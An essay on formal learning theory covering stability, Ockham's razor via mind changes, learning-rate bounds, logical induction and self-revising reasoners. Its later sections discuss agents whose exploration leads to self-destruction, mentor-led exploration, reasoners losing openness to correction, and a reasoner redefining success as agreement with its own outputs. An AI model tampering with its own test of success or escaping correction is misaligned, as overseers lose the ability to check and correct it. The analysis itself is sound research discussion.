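The best reply is to accept all of this and require more than convergence. Lin traces this reply to a 1965 paper by Putnam and generalizes it into the principle that a method is justified only if it meets the highest standard achievable for the question at hand. For the ravens, pointwise convergence is achievable and uniform convergence is not, but there is a standard between the two. A method is *stable* if, in every possible world, it never gives up the true answer once it has given it.

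An ornithologist whose method is stable and converges pointwise can never answer "no" when she has seen only black ravens. To prove this, suppose she answers "no" after seeing n black ravens.

1. Let m be n or any larger number. In some possible world, the first m ravens are black and the next is white. "No" is true in that world, and she gave this answer after n ravens, so stability requires her to give it again after m.
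2. If all ravens are black, she has the same evidence after m ravens as in that other world. She therefore answers "no" here too.
3. Since this holds for every m from n onwards, she answers "no" forever if all ravens are black, and so fails to converge.

The two requirements therefore forbid her to bet against the pattern, even after she has seen only one raven. She can meet both by answering "yes" until the first exception and "no" from then on. Lin explains how a long-run requirement can have consequences for today by comparing it to a rule against drinking and driving. Under that rule, someone who must drive tonight must not drink.

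According to Schulte, stability determines the "what" of generalization but not the "when", so an ornithologist may still suspend judgment on whether all ravens are black. If she does so for the first million black ravens and answers "yes" after that, her method is stable and converges.

Schulte also considers a requirement of speed, which a method fails if some other convergent method settles on the truth at least as early in every world and earlier in at least one. This rules out suspending judgment, because an inquirer who gives a definite answer instead might already be settling on the truth. It also rules out answering "yes" for a while after seeing a white raven. Stability oddly allows this, since someone who does it is not giving up a truth. Stability and speed together leave the ornithologist with exactly one method, which is to answer "yes" from the start and switch to "no" at the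 first exception.

This fully answers the charge that convergentists have no advice for the short run. The advice is rather bold, since few people would generalize about all ravens after seeing only one. But Peirce had already held that a dozen instances justify a crude induction no better than one does.

### Green and grue

Counting changes of mind gives a stricter standard than stability. Schulte applies it to Goodman's puzzle about grue. An emerald sequence is grue(t) if the first t emeralds are green and all later ones are blue. Suppose the sequence is either all green or grue(t) for some t. An inquirer can conjecture "all green" until she sees a blue emerald, and then conjecture the grue hypothesis that fits. She always reaches the truth and changes her mind at most once.

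Another inquirer sees one green emerald and conjectures grue(3). If the next three are also green, she has to change her mind. If green emeralds keep coming, she must at some point conjecture "all green", or she will never reach the truth if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald may then force her to change her mind again. The same can happen to anyone who conjectures a grue hypothesis after seeing only green emeralds. Someone who wants to guarantee at most one change of mind must therefore conjecture "all green" or suspend judgment.

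Salmon had to restrict which predicates an inquirer may use, but this argument works in any language. A person who classifies emeralds as grue or not grue faces the same possible data streams as everyone else and counts the same changes of mind.

The argument depends on which streams are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under some other assumptions, the same reasoning favours projecting grue. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or the first 100 are green and the later ones are blue, though the colour may at some point switch back to green for good. An inquirer who starts with grue(100) changes her mind at most once, either when emerald 101 turns out green or when green returns later. One who starts with "all green" may have to change twice, first to grue(100) when she sees blue emeralds and again when green returns. So after 100 green emeralds, an inquirer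 can guarantee at most one change of mind only by conjecturing that the next will be blue.

Schulte's version favors green because its background assumptions allow one switch from green to blue, at any time, and no switch back. That seems a fair model of Goodman's puzzle, but someone who doubts that the next emerald will be green could also doubt these assumptions.

### Simplicity and changes of mind

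Learning theorists have generalized the emerald result into a defence of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. They argue that someone who starts with simple hypotheses will change her mind fewer times on the way to the truth, whatever the truth is, so they do not need to claim that the world is simple. Kelly compares her to a driver who takes the highway instead of winding back roads.

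The argument needs a definition of simplicity that does not depend on language. One definition ranks hypotheses by elimination. A hypothesis gets rank 0 if some finite evidence would entail it. Those hypotheses are set aside, and a remaining hypothesis gets rank 1 if some finite evidence would entail it, assuming that only the remaining hypotheses are possible. This repeats for higher ranks until no hypotheses are left or none of those left qualifies. Hypotheses with higher ranks count as simpler. Every grue hypothesis has rank 0, because a blue emerald would establish it, and "all green" has rank 1.

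Suppose a physicist assumes that at most two types of particle remain undiscovered, and wants to know how many there are. "Two" has rank 0, since two discoveries would establish it. With "two" set aside, a single discovery would establish "one", so "one" has rank 1 and "none" has rank 2. If she starts with "none" and revises her answer after each discovery, she changes her mind at most twice. If she starts with "one" and no discovery comes, she must eventually switch to "none", and two later discoveries would then force two more changes, for a total of three.

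The Stanford Encyclopedia states two theorems about this ranking, which hold under suitable restrictions:

- An inquirer can reach the truth with at most n changes of mind if and only if the procedure ranks every hypothesis and no rank is higher than n.
- She keeps her changes of mind to the lowest attainable maximum if and only if she adopts only the uniquely simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence and abandons it only when the evidence refutes it. This is an *Ockham theorem*.

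For conservation laws in particle physics, the rank of a theory is the number of independent laws it contains. Schulte's method, which rules out as many unobserved reactions as possible, is the only one that minimizes mind changes, and it needs at most n for n known particles. For causal diagrams, the rank is the number of direct links a diagram leaves out. Sometimes several diagrams with equally few links fit the data, and an inquirer must then suspend judgment to minimize mind changes.

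The ranking fails for many ordinary questions. If the physicist assumes only that the number of undiscovered types is finite, no evidence entails an answer, because another discovery could always follow. No hypothesis gets a rank, and no single limit on how often she changes her mind holds in every world. She still converges if she always answers that she has found every type.

### Giving up a truth for a falsehood

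Genin and Kelly object only to mind changes in which an inquirer abandons a true hypothesis for a false one. An ornithologist asked whether all ravens are black makes such a change if she answers "no" after one black raven, "yes" after several more and "no" again when a white one appears, since her first answer was true. Someone who answers "yes" from the start gives up that answer only after a white raven refutes it.

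In the emerald problem, however, this standard permits projecting grue. An inquirer who conjectures grue(3) keeps it until the evidence refutes it, then moves to "all green" and keeps that unless the evidence refutes it too. She may change her mind twice, but she never abandons a truth, so she is also stable in Lin's sense. The case for projecting green therefore depends on counting every change of mind, including changes from one false hypothesis to another.

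Genin and Kelly also define simplicity without ranks. They call one hypothesis simpler than another if any finite evidence that fits the first also fits the second, but not the reverse. A straight line is simpler than a parabola because a parabola can pass arbitrarily close to points on a line if its bend is small enough. They prove that an inquirer who never returns to a hypothesis she has given up must always conjecture a hypothesis that has no simpler rival. This result applies to the physicist with no upper limit on the number of types, who should conjecture that she has found them all.

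The statistical counterpart of abandoning a truth is what Genin calls a *chance reversal*, where collecting more data makes a method less likely to give the true answer. Common tests have this defect. Suppose a statistician tests whether a coin is fair and rejects fairness only if the number of heads is so high that a fair coin would reach it at most 5% of the time. With five or six tosses, every toss must land heads. If the coin's probability of heads is really 0.8, her chance of detecting the bias is 0.8^5, or about 33%, with five tosses, but only 0.8^6, or about 26%, with six. With eight tosses, seven heads are enough, and her chance rises to 50%. Genin shows that statisticians can often keep such drops below any chosen size, and derives a version of Ockham's razor from this aim.

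### What a deadline costs

None of these requirements implies a date by which an inquirer will have reached the truth. The ornithologist who has seen a million black ravens will change her mind at most once more, but she cannot tell whether she will. A limit on mind changes brings certainty only once an inquirer has made all the changes it allows, as the physicist does with her second discovery. As with the ravens, an inquirer can set a date for reaching the exact truth only when the evidence and the assumptions together entail the answer.

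Inquirers can get a deadline if they accept an approximate answer, a small risk of error and an assumption about how they obtain their data. For a long-run frequency, the assumption is that the observations are independent and have the same probability p of success. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability that the observed frequency after n observations misses p by ε or more to

2e^(−2nε²).

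The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, as does the regret bound for meta-induction. For any positive number s, the probability that the frequency exceeds p by at least ε is at most e^(−snε) times the expected value of e^(s × excess), where the excess is the number of successes minus np. Because the trials are independent, this expected value is a product of n factors, and by the lemma each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The resulting bound, e^(−snε + ns²/8), is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for shortfalls of at least ε, so the probability of a deviation in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

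With ε = 0.05, the bound drops below 5% at n = 738, so that many observations put the observed frequency within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence. Chebyshev's inequality required 2,000. Requiring this accuracy by a fixed sample size also rules out rivals to the straight rule that converge slowly, such as the one with K = 1,000,000.

A similar calculation works for rules that sort cases into two classes, such as pictures with and without a sea bass. Suppose an inquirer has a list of a million rules, one of which is always right. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument. A rule that is wrong in at least 1% of cases has a probability of at most 0.99^n of getting n independent examples all right. The probability that any such rule on the list does so is therefore at most 1,000,000 × 0.99^n, which is below 5% when n is 1,682. So,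 with 95% confidence, any rule on the list that fits all 1,682 examples is wrong in less than 1% of cases. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the length of the list. For a trillion rules, about 3,050 are enough.

### When the truth is not on the list

If the inquirer has no reason to think that any rule on her list is always right, she can apply Hoeffding's inequality to all million rules at once. With about 88,000 examples, she can be 95% confident that every rule's error rate on the examples is within one percentage point of its true error rate. In that case, the rule with the fewest errors on the examples has a true error rate at most two points above the lowest on the list.

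Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. The inquirer does not have to assume that her list contains a good rule. If it doesn't, she will probably find out, because even the best rule on the list will make many errors on the examples.

Infinite lists can also have deadlines if they are not too flexible. The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the largest number of cases that its rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines drawn across a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A class has a deadline that holds for every distribution of cases if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg derives from this theorem a version of Ockham's razor that advises inquirers who want a deadline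 to choose a class with few ways to fit the data. He points out that this advice must be balanced against other considerations, since the simplest class contains only one rule and leaves nothing to learn.

The class of all polynomial curves has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough to guarantee accuracy across the whole class. An inquirer who wants to keep the class can divide it into simpler classes, give each a weight, and trade off fit against simplicity. In the simplest case, each class contains just one rule. With 10,000 examples, the true error rate of a rule with weight 2^(−20) is within about 3 percentage points of its observed rate. For a rule with weight 2^(−1000), the margin is about 19 points. These margins hold for all the rules simultaneously with 95% confidence.

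An investigator cannot say in advance when her error rate will be low, but she can calculate an upper limit on it at any sample size she fixed beforehand. James said that no bell tolls when we have found the truth. Under independent sampling, a low upper limit does provide a signal, but the signal can be wrong, and it indicates only that a rule is nearly right.

Such guarantees, like Mayo's error rates, describe a procedure and not a particular conclusion. Sterkenburg notes that the inquirer needs a further step to infer that a rule that has just made few errors is probably a good one. One such step is to argue that so few errors would have been very improbable if the rule were not good.

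### Learning that can be arbitrarily slow

Some methods converge under much weaker assumptions. A classifier is *universally consistent* if its error rate approaches the lowest achievable rate whatever the distribution of cases, so long as the examples are independent. Some of these classifiers label a new case by looking at the most similar examples. But nobody can say how long they will take to converge. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that however slowly a sequence of numbers shrinks to zero, every classifier has some distribution on which its excess error exceeds those numbers at infinitely many sample sizes. As Devroye and Lugosi (1995) explain, this distribution stays the same as the sample grows, whereas in the usual worst-case results it may change with the sample size.

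Learning can be this slow when cases come in infinitely many kinds and an independent coin toss has fixed the correct label for each. Suppose half of all cases belong to a trillion equally common kinds, a quarter to a vastly larger number of kinds, an eighth to a still larger number, and so on. After a million examples, a learner has met almost none of the kinds and is wrong about half the time. After many trillions, she knows the kinds in the first group but is still wrong in about a quarter of all cases. She will eventually meet every kind, so her error rate approaches zero, but large enough groups can make this take arbitrarily long.

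Bousquet and colleagues asked how fast learners can be if they restrict the possible rules but not the distribution of cases. They assume that rules with arbitrarily low error are available. Apart from trivial classes, they found only three possibilities:

| Best attainable error after n examples | Example |
|---|---|
| Shrinks exponentially, like e^(−n) | Cut-offs at a whole number |
| Shrinks like 1/n | Cut-offs at any real number |
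| Can shrink arbitrarily slowly | All rules whatsoever |

A game separates the two faster rates. An opponent names a case and the learner guesses its label. The opponent may then declare the guess wrong, but only if some rule in the class still fits everything declared so far. For cut-offs at a real number, the opponent can continue forever by naming points inside the interval that remains. For cut-offs at a whole number, the game ends soon after the opponent declares that some case lies above the cut-off, since only finitely many cut-offs remain. Bousquet and colleagues prove that exponential learning is possible exactly when some method makes only finitely many errors on every data stream that the rules allow. This condition is very close to the pointwise guarantee for the ravens, so such a guarantee does affect the speed of learning when sampling is random.

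An exponential rate still does not determine how many examples are enough, because its constants depend on the unknown distribution. A published example can be restated using an invented disease that occurs in only one village. Village k has k residents, any of whom may have the disease. If a doctor diagnoses nobody until she sees a case, and then learns who is ill in that village, her error rate falls exponentially whatever the distribution. But for any number of examples, there is a village so large that she will have met hardly any of its residents. No number of examples is therefore enough for every village, and the class of possible illness patterns has infinite VC dimension.

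*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption that the class contains nearly perfect rules and studies how fast a learner's error rate approaches that of the best rules in the class. There are four possible rates: exponential for finite classes, just short of exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow. Without the assumption, learning is slower for many classes, but the same condition as before determines which classes require arbitrarily slow learning.

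An inquirer who learns slowly can still find out how well she is doing. Machine learning researchers usually test a finished classifier on fresh examples, and 738 examples are enough to estimate its error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But if the error rate is 20%, she can't tell from the test whether training on a million more examples would reduce it to 1% or leave it unchanged.

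### Checking the assumptions

The deadlines depend on a restricted class of rules and on independent sampling from a fixed distribution. An inquirer can check the class against the data, because high error rates show that it contains no good rule. But she cannot tell from the error rates which class to try next, so Laudan's problem of finding a replacement remains.

She can only partly test the sampling assumption. If the frequency of success differs greatly between the first and second halves of her data, something has probably changed. But no finite sample can show that the distribution will stay the same, because the sample would be identical if the distribution changed at the next observation. An engineer who tests a machine 738 times in winter knows little about how it will behave in a heatwave. Sterkenburg cites experts who disagree about how often the assumption is realistic. Peter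 Grünwald thinks it may be in some situations, and Glenn Shafer is more sceptical.

Anyone who relies on a deadline therefore needs assurance that past throws of a die, in Peirce's example, resemble a random sample of future ones. Peirce left open where that assurance comes from. The meta-inductivist's regret bound holds without it, but limits only how far she can fall behind the methods in her pool. Carnap's demand for advice about finite evidence can be met only by assuming a good deal about how the future will resemble the past.

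### Whether stability is worth wanting

Stability requires no assumption about sampling, but it matters only to people who have a reason to want it. Wanting to be right as often as possible is not enough, because a less stable method is right more often in some possible worlds and less often in others. Suppose two ornithologists are asked after each raven they see whether all ravens are black. One answers "yes" until a white raven appears. The other, who is contrary, answers "no" for the first 100 black ravens and then "yes" until a white raven appears. If the first white raven is number 1,000, the contrary ornithologist is right 100 times before then and the other is never right. If all ravens are black, the contrary ornithologist is wrong 100 times and the other is never wrong.

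Lin's appeal to the highest attainable standard does not settle the matter either, because standards can conflict. Someone could demand that a method converge and also be right at the first observation in every world with a non-black raven. A method can meet this standard, but only by answering "no" after the first black raven, which stability forbids. The standard is contrived, but a defender of stability has to explain why stability is better. Lin acknowledges this by making the principle conditional on a correct ranking of standards.

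One of the two reasons Schulte mentions for wanting stable beliefs comes from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that true opinions are of little value if they run away. Some modern philosophers similarly hold that a true belief is knowledge only if no further evidence would lead the believer to give it up. This is a good reason not to abandon truths, at least for someone who wants knowledge and not just a high proportion of correct answers. It supports generalizing about ravens but gives no reason to prefer green to grue.

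The other reason, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, is that changing theories takes effort and resources. This applies to every change of mind, so it supports green over grue. But its strength depends on how much the change requires, which is a lot for physicists who would have to rebuild a laboratory and almost nothing for an ornithologist with a notebook. Neither reason helps someone who has to bet on the next raven, because she needs to know how likely it is to be black, and even a perfectly stable method may not provide that probability.

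## Whether the guarantee survives when a method revises its own rules

An ornithologist who assumes that all ravens are black until she sees a white one follows the same rule throughout. But scientists also change their rules. In the 1940s, for example, medical researchers began assigning patients to treatments at random because they no longer trusted comparisons between groups of patients that doctors had selected. A convergence theorem applies to a fixed method, set of hypotheses and test of success. A reasoner that revises its own standards may change all three, so it isn't obvious that the theorems still apply.

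### A rule for changing rules

Suppose an ornithologist has one rule for answering questions about ravens and another for deciding, from the evidence so far, when to replace the first. For any finite body of evidence, the two together determine which answering rule is in force and what it outputs. Together they are therefore an inductive method, and every theorem about inductive methods applies to them. The same is true if she adds a rule for changing the replacement rule.

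The negative theorems apply in full to methods that revise their own rules. An inquirer who revises her rules still cannot settle in the limit whether there are finitely many types of particle. A computer program that rewrites itself is still a computable predictor, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it.

The positive theorems apply only to the whole method, including the way it changes its rules. Suppose the question is whether all ravens are black. For any number k, there is a rule that answers "no" for the first k black ravens and "yes" after that, but answers "no" permanently once a non-black raven appears. Each of these rules converges to the right answer in every possible world. But an ornithologist who adopts the rule with k = 2n after seeing n black ravens will answer "no" forever, even if all ravens are black. If she changes rules only finitely often in each world, she does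 converge, because the last rule she adopts does.

All this assumes that her revisions cannot change the test of success. If she could define a correct answer as whatever her current rule outputs, she would always be correct, and the theorem would no longer have any bearing on ravens.

### Methods that check methods

Laudan proposed that scientists revise their rules in light of evidence. Nola and Sankey (2000), in *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend*, explain that he would test each rule of scientific method by how well it has served its purpose in the past. He starts with a version of Reichenbach's straight rule, and any rule that passes can then help test others. Briesen and the meta-inductivists also judge methods by their track records.

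In *Naturalism Logicized*, an essay in Nola and Sankey's collection, Kelly repeats Nola's objection that historians can look up whether a theory fitted the data of its time, but not whether it was true, so the record cannot show how often a rule has led to the truth. Kelly adds that Laudan never explains what a series of methods checking other methods would achieve.

Kelly (2007), in *How to Do Things with an Infinite Regress*, defines the *presupposition* of a method as the claim that the actual world is one where the method succeeds. A second method can check this presupposition, a third can check the presupposition of the second, and so on. Kelly asks whether someone who saw only the verdicts, and none of the data, could combine them into a single method that converges to the truth about the original hypothesis. If not, the checking is pointless. He therefore rates a regress by the strongest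 performance that a single method could achieve using only its verdicts.

Suppose an astronomer wants to know whether exactly one star of a certain mass exists, and assumes that she will eventually observe every such star. Her method answers "no" until she finds one and "yes" from then on, so it succeeds unless there are two or more. A checker endorses the method until she finds a second star and rejects it after that. Someone who hears only the method's answers and the checker's verdicts can repeat the method's answer while the checker endorses it and reverse the answer afterwards. This person says "no" before any star appears, "yes" after one and "no" after two, and so reaches the truth in every world with at most two changes of mind.

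The combination works because the method eventually settles on an answer. If it alternated between "yes" and "no" forever, it would fail in every world, and a checker that always rejected it would be right, but we could learn nothing about the stars from their verdicts.

Kelly proves that longer finite chains work in the same way if the last checker succeeds in every possible world. Its verdict shows whether the checker before it is right, and one can reason backwards to the hypothesis. If the methods in a chain need at most two, three and one mind changes, the combined method needs at most six. Checking lets an inquirer succeed in more worlds, but she may change her mind more often and will typically take longer to converge. Checking can never settle a question that no single method could settle.

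A sceptic will ask what justifies the last checker. Kelly's reply is that a chain can be useful even if it has no last member and every method in it fails in some worlds. Suppose that it meets these conditions:

- Each method starts by accepting the claim it examines and can change its verdict only once.
- The first method succeeds whenever the hypothesis is true, and each later one succeeds wherever its predecessor does.
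- In every possible world, at least one method in the chain succeeds.

The inquirer can then accept the hypothesis until some method in the chain rejects the claim it is examining. If the hypothesis is true, every method succeeds and examines a true claim, so none rejects. If the hypothesis is false, consider the earliest method that succeeds. The claim it examines is false, whether that claim is the hypothesis itself or the presupposition of its predecessor, so the method will reject it. The inquirer can add another method whenever someone challenges the latest one, so she doesn't need infinitely many at once.

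This result depends on the requirement that later methods succeed wherever earlier ones do. Without it, every hypothesis has a chain of this kind, including hypotheses that no method can settle. For example, a method could always accept the hypothesis while its checker always ends up rejecting the method, whatever the data. The method is right if the hypothesis is true, and the checker is right if the hypothesis is false. In each world, one of them is right, but their verdicts are the same in all worlds, so nobody can learn anything from them.

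Kelly also finds conditions under which an unordered chain is as good as a single method that settles the hypothesis in the limit. The conditions are that no checker ever settles on endorsing a method that fails, and that in every world some checker settles on endorsing its predecessor. These are assumptions about the checkers, and the verdicts alone cannot confirm them. An endless regress can therefore replace a method that works in every world, but some knowledge of which methods work in which worlds is still needed.

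### A market in mathematical claims

Kelly assumes that a checker can work out mathematically where a method succeeds. A reasoner with limited computing power cannot foresee all the consequences of its own rules, so it has to judge some mathematical claims before it can prove them. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent Bayesian must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

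*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the most developed convergence guarantee for a reasoner of this kind. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic whose proof has at most n characters.

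A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. It is efficient if the time it takes to calculate its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, many ways of assigning truth and falsity to sentences are consistent with the theorems published so far, and each gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. If "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents every day, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day, because each share would be worth a dollar once the theorem appeared.

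A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader can profit from bad prices without knowing which sentences are true. For example, if a sentence and its negation together cost 80 cents, buying both guarantees a profit of 20 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. The program lists all the efficient traders and combines them into one giant trader, giving each a positive weight and limiting its losses. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices always exist, because the rules require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. The giant trader's total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. This means no efficient trader can exploit the market, because the giant trader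 copies a fixed fraction of each trader's orders and has limited total losses on the others, so it would also gain without limit.

The price of every sentence converges. To see why, suppose a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price was below 40 and sell it when the price was above 60. The trader would make at least 20 cents each time without ever risking more than 40, and so would exploit the market. In the full proof, the trader buys and sells gradually to meet the continuity requirement. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute.

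A program that only waited for proofs could achieve that much for theorems, but a logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar as n grows, even if its proof is so long that it won't appear for centuries.

The formal language can describe the market itself, so the program also sets prices for claims about its own prices. For example, there can be a sentence for each day stating that its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar; otherwise, a share is worth nothing. The prices converge to 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side they will fall on.

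Two other theorems concern the program's later prices. Its current price for a sentence approaches the price it currently expects to set later, so in the long run it does not expect the price to rise or fall on average. It also has *self-trust*, meaning that its current probability for a claim, conditional on its later probability being above 95%, is at least about 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues state this theorem with a slightly blurred threshold because an exact one would make it false for paradoxical sentences.

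The program's trust in its later opinions does not by itself show that those opinions are correct. The convergence theorem does show this for sentences that the axioms prove or refute. For others, such as the statement that the axioms are consistent, the program never reaches certainty, although it learns to assign a high probability to the claim that a search of any given length will find no contradiction. Logical induction is also a limited model of self-revision, because it changes the prices but not the program that sets them, the list of traders or the deductive process.

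The guarantee has a serious limitation, which is that no computable function gives a date by which the price of each theorem will be close to a dollar. If there were such a function, one could find out whether a sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the deadline when the price was too low. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than a dollar. This would be a general procedure for recognizing theorems, which is impossible for any theory that can describe computer programs.

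Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal", and nobody can direct the program to work on the claims that matter most. Changing its prices on any finite number of days would still leave it a logical inductor, so Carnap's objection about the short run applies here too.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later extended the approach from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). They consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among options. Efficiently computable hypotheses recommend options and promise certain rewards. The agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they promise. Testing is necessary because an agent, unlike someone watching a market, may never learn what a rejected option would have yielded.

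### How one early failure can become permanent

Suppose a reasoner chooses between two options in each round. It knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds 80% of the time, but the reasoner starts with an estimate of one half for B and revises it as results come in. It always chooses the option with the higher estimate, and chooses B if the estimates are equal.

The reasoner therefore tries B first. With probability 0.2, B fails, the estimate for B drops below one half, and the reasoner switches to A. It then learns nothing more about B, so the estimate never recovers and the reasoner chooses A, the worse option, forever.

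Later bad luck can have the same effect. If the reasoner uses the straight rule after the first trial, it abandons B as soon as B's failures outnumber its successes. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. The first trial fails with probability 0.2, which is enough. If it succeeds, with probability 0.8, failures must then exceed successes by two in the later trials. That requires gaining a lead of one twice, which has probability x². So x = 0.2 + 0.8x², and the relevant solution is x = 0.25.

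The straight rule would converge to B's true rate if results kept arriving, but the reasoner's choices cut off the results. The same can happen when A and B are methods of inquiry and the reasoner abandons the better method after a poor start. Meta-inductivists avoid this problem only because they see every method's predictions, including those of methods they aren't using.

A trial period reduces the risk of a permanent mistake but doesn't restore the guarantee. If the reasoner always tries B ten times before deciding, B still has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. Only continued exploration removes the risk. Suppose the reasoner also tries B in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever its current estimate. The number of trials then grows without limit, so the estimate converges to 0.8 with probability one, and from some round onwards the reasoner always prefers B.

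The reasoner loses little by exploring this way. The first 10,000 rounds contain 100 compulsory trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that B yields a payoff in half of them or fewer is at most e^(−18), or about one in 66 million. If B yielded a payoff only 20% of the time, the reasoner would lose about 30 payoffs in these trials. As the trials become rarer, the average loss per round approaches zero.

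### When exploring is dangerous

Exploration does little harm only if the reasoner can recover from a bad trial. Suppose it has never tried a third option, C. In one possible world, C succeeds 95% of the time, more often than A or B. In another, C destroys the reasoner immediately. The evidence is the same in both worlds until the reasoner tries C, so it has the same probability q of ever trying C in both. It therefore misses the better option forever with probability 1 − q in the first world and is destroyed with probability q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so no strategy can make both small.

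In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter call an agent strongly optimal if its expected future reward approaches the maximum obtainable from its current position. They prove that no agent achieves this in every environment that follows a deterministic computable rule. This is because an option that has given no reward so far may become the best one later. An agent has to keep trying the option to catch such a change, but if the change never comes, it keeps sacrificing reward.

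A weaker standard requires only that the shortfall approach zero on average over time, which allows increasingly rare trials. Lattimore and Hutter showed that some agent meets this standard for certain ways of discounting future rewards, though that agent is not computable.

Both standards compare the agent's performance with the best it can still achieve from its current position. An agent that has destroyed itself can't do any better, so it counts as optimal. This is why optimality can be guaranteed even in an environment with traps, and why the guarantee may not be worth having.

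In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter study agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, it will with probability one end up either destroyed or incapacitated, which roughly means that it loses the power to bring about events such as its own destruction.

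If every exploratory trial has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 trials and about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. A guarantee of convergence requires infinitely many trials. The probability of surviving all of them is zero, so making the trials rarer delays the harm but does not prevent it.

Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, giving the mentor control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, the agent is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the mentor, but it may never discover a better option that the mentor avoids. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the mentor knows and how much harm an irreversible mistake could do.

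### Conditions for a guarantee

For a reasoner that revises itself, a guarantee of reaching the truth requires four conditions:

- The truth stays within reach of its hypotheses.
- Evidence keeps arriving about the options and hypotheses that it has to compare.
- Revision stays possible.
- Success does not come to mean agreement with its current standards.

A method can fairly easily avoid losing the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is on its list from the start. A Bayesian who gives every hypothesis on a list a positive probability never reduces one to zero unless the evidence rules it out. A reasoner that drops hypotheses from its list can keep a record of them and return to each from time to time. But neither precaution helps with a hypothesis that was never on the list. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that what a model leaves out does not even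 widen its margins of error, and that a procedure for checking the model would have to make assumptions of its own. On the morning before the holiday, when it is about to be slaughtered, the turkey in his example is more confident than ever that it will be fed.

This is slightly overstated, because an omission often causes prediction errors. But the errors don't reveal which hypothesis is missing, and the turkey sees none until it is too late. Listing every computable hypothesis isn't a complete solution either, because no computable method can learn all of them.

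An ornithologist who only watches ravens keeps getting evidence without effort, as does a program that can always calculate further. Steady evidence is harder to get for an agent whose choices determine what it observes. If its mistakes are reversible, the agent can schedule regular trials. If they might be irreversible, it can learn from others who have already taken the risk, but its guarantee then covers only what they have tried.

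A reasoner can lose the ability to revise by breaking down or by adopting a rule that forbids further changes. Its designers can guard against such a rule by using a revision procedure that the reasoner cannot change, as in a logical inductor, but then any mistake in that procedure is permanent.

If the reasoner can change the procedure too, its chance of remaining open to correction depends on how quickly the risk of an irrevocable mistake falls. With a constant risk of 1% a year, it has about a 37% chance of avoiding such a mistake for a century and no chance of avoiding one forever. If the risk in year n is 1/(n + 1)², the chance of avoiding one forever is (3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × …, which equals one half. A reasoner whose risk falls quickly enough can therefore have a good chance of remaining open to correction, though not a certainty.

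In the market for mathematical claims, the test of success stays independent because the deductive process determines what a share is worth, and prices do not influence that process. Observations can test predictions in the same way, provided that the reasoner cannot tamper with them.

However, forbidding all changes to the test would be a mistake. In his essay, Kelly endorses Laudan's view that inquirers may criticize an aim as unachievable. For example, when a proof shows that no possible method can decide a question with certainty, Kelly recommends trying to settle it in the limit. But a reasoner that lowered its aim whenever its current method failed, without such a proof, could end up with an aim it was bound to achieve.

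The meanings of scientific terms may also change, so that a sentence is true as one generation uses it and false as the next does. Kelly suggests requiring only that, from some point on, inquirers always be right about the sentence as they then understand it. He reports that inquiry could achieve less if the sentence's truth value also had to stop changing eventually. Inquirers could still be wrong about the sentence in its new sense, so there is still an independent test of their answers. There is no such test if a reasoner can judge a revision only by its current standards, as may happen when a language model checks its own answer without new information.

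## Evidence from language models that revise their own answers

Researchers can measure how a language model's accuracy changes as it revises its own answers. They ask it questions with known answers, withhold those answers while it revises, and count its correct answers after each round.

### Two probabilities

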